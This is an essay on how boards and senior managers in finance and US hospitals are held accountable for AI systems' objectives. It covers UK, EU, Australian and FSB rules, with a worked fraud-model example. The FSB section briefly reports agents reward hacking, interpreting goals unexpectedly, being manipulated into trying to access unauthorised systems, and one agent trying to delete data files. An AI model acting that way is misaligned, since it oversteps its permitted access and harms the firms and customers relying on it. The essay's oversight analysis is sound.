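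An ordinary computer failure is the best guide to how regulators would treat such a case. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them could not use their accounts for days or weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage and supervise the bank's main IT supplier. Among other things, he had not made sure TSB had enough evidence that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that its model predicts fraud, without asking how the vendor defines fraud, takes a similar risk.

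In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI. The FCA published its examples of good and bad practice in October, but what counts as a reasonable step still depends on the facts of each case.

### Europe, Australia and US hospitals

EU law requires a bank's management body to define, oversee and be accountable for the bank's governance. A 2024 amendment, due to apply from January 2026, adds a requirement for written statements of the individual duties of executive directors and senior managers, similar to those in the UK. An insurer's management body is ultimately responsible for the firm's compliance with Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive.

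The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most EU financial firms since January 2025. It requires the management body to approve and oversee the arrangements for managing technology risk, and its members to keep their knowledge up to date through regular training. National authorities can penalise individual members for breaches, subject to national law. DORA covers most AI systems as technology, but it mainly concerns security and continuity. For example, a fraud model could turn away far too many honest customers for years without causing an interruption that the firm would have to report under DORA.

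Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers since March 2025. Accountable executives and directors must act with due skill, care and diligence and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law. Regulators can disqualify those who don't, and the firm must reduce their deferred pay. Directors also owe a general duty of care and diligence under company law. Mondaq's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* cites *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 decision about the casino company Star, in which the Federal Court observed that this duty extends to non-financial risks. An Australian director can breach this duty through carelessness alone, which is not enough to breach Delaware's duty of oversight.

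The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension trustees, set out its own expectations in a letter of 30 April 2026, based on a review of selected large firms in late 2025 (APRA, 2026). Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) write in *APRA's AI letter* that these are the regulator's first published expectations of boards specifically on AI. Mondaq's *APRA Provides New Minimum Expectations Amid Growing AI Security Risks* reports that directors should know enough about AI to set strategy and challenge managers, and should oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite. It adds that firms should assign an owner to each system throughout its life and involve people in high-risk decisions.

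APRA did not propose new requirements "at this stage", but lawyers expect it to use its existing powers against firms that fail to improve. In May ASIC, which regulates companies and financial markets, went further on one point by telling firms to put its letter before their board and risk committee. Directors who received the letter would struggle to claim later that they had not been warned. But the letter was mainly about cyber risks from advanced AI and, as with DORA, a board could respond to it fully without discussing what its credit model optimises for.

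If a US hospital treats Medicare patients, federal rules make its board responsible for the hospital's own conduct and for services that contractors provide, which would include many vendors' AI tools. The board is also responsible for a programme to measure and improve the quality of care. A hospital that breaks these rules risks losing its Medicare payments, but the rules do not themselves make board members pay damages. Most community hospitals are non-profit and have no shareholders who could sue, so the state attorney general is the main enforcer of the board's duties under state law.

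No court or regulator in any of these places appears to have held a director or manager personally liable because an AI system had the wrong objective. The families in the nH Predict case sued the insurer and its subsidiary, and their main remaining claims concern contracts. To hold an individual liable, someone would have to show that the objective led to a breach and that this individual should have prevented it. The second step is especially hard because few firms record who chose the label.

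### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB's recommendations create no legal duties, but they describe more fully than most laws what a board might do. The final version, published on 15 October 2026, contains twelve practices, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes as voluntary, with more expected of large firms and for critical uses. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), written about the June draft, predicts that they will influence supervisors anyway. A regulator deciding whether a manager took reasonable steps could use them as evidence of what other firms do.

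Practices 1 to 4 cover the whole organisation, and the FSB explained them at length in June. Under practice 1, the board and senior managers align AI with the firm's business model, strategy and risk appetite. They define the outcomes they expect from AI, which for a fraud model in effect means stating the model's purpose. They also set boundaries, which might include forbidding fully automated decisions in critical areas. The board also chooses what information it needs to judge whether its approach still works.

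Practice 2 calls for clear roles, for example across the three lines, and for the people who test and audit systems to work separately from those who develop them. Under Practice 3, firms should include AI in their risk management and keep a record of each use. The June draft suggested recording a system's intended and prohibited applications, its assumptions, its data and the people accountable for it, but did not list the label, loss function or reward. The FSB revised its advice on documentation before October, according to DIGIT, but a firm that kept to the June list could have a complete inventory and still not know what its models optimise for.

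Under Practice 4, firms would adapt as AI changes by training directors to oversee it, learning from near misses, and reconsidering old assumptions. For the fraud model, a near miss might be a junior analyst noticing that the complaints system records every dispute over undelivered goods as fraud.

The other eight practices deal with individual systems: risk assessment, selection, data governance, explainability, performance measurement, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers. In its June advice on performance, the FSB suggested "periodically confirming that established performance metrics continue to be appropriate". This comes closest to a check for a specification gap, and a board could extend it beyond the metrics managers report to include the target developers use in training.

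The main changes after the consultation concern agents. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses and wants firms to define clearly when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB also dropped its June suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In its final report, it instead warns that agents don't reason like people and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

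The new wording is an improvement. A new employee whose manager tells her to resolve arrears cases quickly will usually understand, without written instructions, that she must not hide payment holidays from borrowers, but an agent with the same instruction may close cases by the fastest permitted route. The June draft already listed goal misalignment and reward hacking among the causes of agents' errors, but the comparison with employees could have encouraged managers to rely on common sense that the agent might lack.

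An agent's goals can also change in effect after approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorized systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

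### What a board could approve for the fraud model

A board can state a purpose and set limits without choosing a threshold. The table uses invented figures to show how directors and managers might divide the decisions about the fraud model in the audit example.

| Subject | The board approves | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce losses from payments that customers did not authorise, while serving honest customers of every group | The label, data, loss function and type of model |
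| False declines | Between 1 and 3 per 1,000 honest payments each month, and no more than 6 per 1,000 for any large group of customers | The cost ratio and threshold, with approval from the independent risk committee |
| Forbidden targets | Fraud losses alone, the number of payments declined, or how profitable a customer is | Which other measures to use in training and tuning |
| Evidence | A justification of the label, a relabelled sample and false declines by group, before launch and every six months | The tests, sample sizes and methods |
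| Escalation | Tell the board if false declines leave the range, label errors pass 5% or an emergency threshold lasts more than three days | How to respond in the first hours, within the approved limits |

The range has a lower limit because an unusually low rate of false declines may mean the model is missing fraud. It also needs a limit for groups because the overall rate can hide a high rate in one group. If 5% of honest payments come from people who recently moved abroad, and the model declines 20 in every 1,000 of these but only about 1 in 1,000 of the rest, the overall rate is still an acceptable 2 or so per 1,000.

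Limits on outcomes also stay useful for longer than limits on settings. If the board fixed the threshold at 10% and developers then changed how the model calculates its scores, the same threshold could turn away twice as many people. Directors would have to approve every technical change or risk relying on a threshold whose effect had changed without their knowledge.

These limits would have worked in March. The bank handles about two million payments a month and normally declines about 4,000 honest ones, or 2 per 1,000. The emergency threshold added roughly 300 a day. If it had lasted only the permitted three days, the monthly rate would have been about 2.5 per 1,000, inside the range. It lasted eleven days and raised the rate to about 3.7. The board would have heard about the episode on the fourth day because of the time limit, and again at the end of the month because of the rate.

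The bank first has to measure false declines. Staff could contact the customers behind a random sample of 400 declined payments each month. If the bank declines 5,000 payments in a month and 80% of the sample are legitimate, it has turned away about 4,000 legitimate payments, give or take 200. That is accurate enough for the board's range, provided most customers reply and fraudsters don't answer for them.

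The board still depends on managers to choose the label the model is trained on. Directors can require a written reason for using customers' reports of fraud as the label, and can ask an independent reviewer whether that reason is convincing. They will rarely be able to tell for themselves that older customers report fraud less often, but they can refuse to approve the model until someone has checked for such differences in reporting.

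### Pay and sales targets

A manager's bonus can undermine an objective the board has approved. Suppose the head of card payments earns a bonus that depends on reducing fraud losses but not on false declines. She has a reason to lower the threshold for declining payments until false declines reach the board's limit of 3 per 1,000. If the extra declined payments have an average fraud probability of 7%, the bank blocks about 150 more frauds a month and turns away 2,000 more legitimate payments. Her figures improve and she stays within the board's limit, but at the approved costs of £90 per missed fraud and £10 per false decline, the bank avoids £13,500 of fraud and causes £20,000 of harm.

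The risk committee's approval of the cost ratio should prevent this, but she can press the committee to change the ratio, and she will have real evidence that fraud is falling. Basing her bonus on the combined cost of both kinds of mistake, using the committee's values, would be safer. Those values may be wrong, but she would gain nothing by departing from them.

Wells Fargo staff pursued a sales target in ways that defeated its purpose. The bank wanted lasting relationships with customers and measured those relationships partly by how many products each customer held. Under pressure to meet sales goals, staff opened possibly as many as 3.5 million accounts without proper permission. In 2020 the OCC banned the bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking for life, and he agreed to pay $17.5 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business, later agreed to pay $17 million.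 The case did not involve AI, but it is the nearest precedent for holding managers liable over a badly chosen target. A bank would be setting the same target if it trained a marketing agent to maximise products per customer.

Boards can create similar pressure when they measure the use of AI itself. The FSB's June draft describes financial groups that set targets for AI adoption, including productivity and cost, and struggled to choose suitable measures of value. A team that must show savings from its loan agent will be reluctant to report that borrowers would do better with slower conversations. The draft also suggests rewarding human reviewers for the quality of their decisions. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of cases she clears has good reason to approve whatever the agent proposes.

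### How much boards know

APRA's review provides the strongest official evidence on directors' competence. IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* quotes the finding in APRA's letter that "many Boards are still developing the technical literacy required to provide effective challenge". APRA also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations without examining how models might go wrong. The supervisors spoke to the firms directly, which makes this better evidence than a questionnaire. But they selected a group of large institutions and reported "many" rather than a figure, so readers cannot calculate a national rate from the finding or apply it to small banks.

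Governance surveys mostly measure whether firms have formal structures in place. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey of 118 firms, 84% reported having a person accountable for their approach to AI, while 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Both can be true of the same firm, since it can name an accountable person without giving her anyone who understands the model. The answers were self-reported, and the survey predates most AI agents.

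The American evidence is weaker. Aldridge and Krawciw counted 24 policies in 75 money managers' filings and ran a LinkedIn poll about agents, but neither shows whether a board read a policy or whether the policy requires anyone to check a model's target. Money managers are also a poor guide to banks and hospitals, which have different supervisors.

Training may help, depending on what it teaches. In one FSB case study, directors and senior managers took master classes to develop the "transformative mindset" needed to redesign their firms around AI. Such a course could make a director more enthusiastic about a vendor's proposal without teaching them how to question it. An hour on the cost of declining legitimate payments would be more useful for overseeing a fraud model.

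### Process, substance and reliance on experts

A competent board can approve a system properly and then lose track of what it does. Erpenbach argues in *Board Oversight of AI* that inventories, approvals and audit trails are necessary but not sufficient, because a system can keep its approval while its role changes. A tool adopted to summarise documents may end up ranking them, and staff may follow a recommendation so routinely that it becomes the decision. The paperwork stays in order because nobody has formally introduced anything new.

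She proposes a regular "functional continuity review" to check that a system still affects the same decision and carries the same risk as when the firm approved it. At each review, the board would ask what the system now does and who relies on it. Her article is a short opinion piece with no data on how often systems' roles change, though its examples are plausible. The review would miss a mistake that was there from the start. For example, if a bank approved a model for three-year loans that has always predicted only first-year defaults, the review would find that its role hadn't changed.

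The opposing view is that directors should choose good experts and leave the models to them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, and on advisers the company selected with reasonable care. This view has sound reasons behind it, since directors work part-time and few can read code. If they set the fraud threshold themselves, the head of payments could blame them for the results, and a validator would hesitate to criticise the board's own decision. A confident director with a little knowledge might also overrule a correct model because it declined a friend.

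Courts outside Delaware have limited how far directors can rely on managers and auditors. In 2011 an Australian court found that directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and auditors had also missed the error, but the court held that directors must read and understand the accounts themselves. An attentive director with ordinary knowledge of the business could have noticed that error, whereas a miscalibrated model score is rarely so easy to spot.

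Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, reported large profits from trading that supposedly carried almost no risk while hiding losses that eventually reached £827 million. An English court later disqualified three former Barings directors, holding that directors may delegate work but must understand the business well enough to supervise the people doing it. The Barings directors needed to ask how nearly riskless trading could earn so much, but nobody expected them to check each trade. Directors can ask the same kind of question, without knowing any statistics, when a fraud model halves losses and managers report no increase in false declines.

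Much of the disagreement disappears once someone separates the decisions that need expertise from those that don't. A statistician knows better than a director whether scores are calibrated, but she has no special authority on how much inconvenience to honest customers is acceptable to prevent a pound of fraud. A board that leaves this to her has delegated a policy decision to someone who may not realise she is making it. Choosing the label requires both expertise and the board's judgment. Directors should rely on an expert to explain which customers fail to report fraud, then decide for themselves whether "reported by the customer" is a good enough substitute for "fraud".

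Delaware law can discourage a board from commissioning a review of its labels, because a board that ignores a review's warning of illegality may be worse off than one that set up ordinary reporting and never received the warning. In the UK and Australia, directors can breach their duties through a lack of reasonable care, so failing to commission a review may itself be a breach. A board that commissions a review should therefore decide beforehand who will respond to its findings and by what date, and record its reasons if it accepts a risk instead of correcting it.
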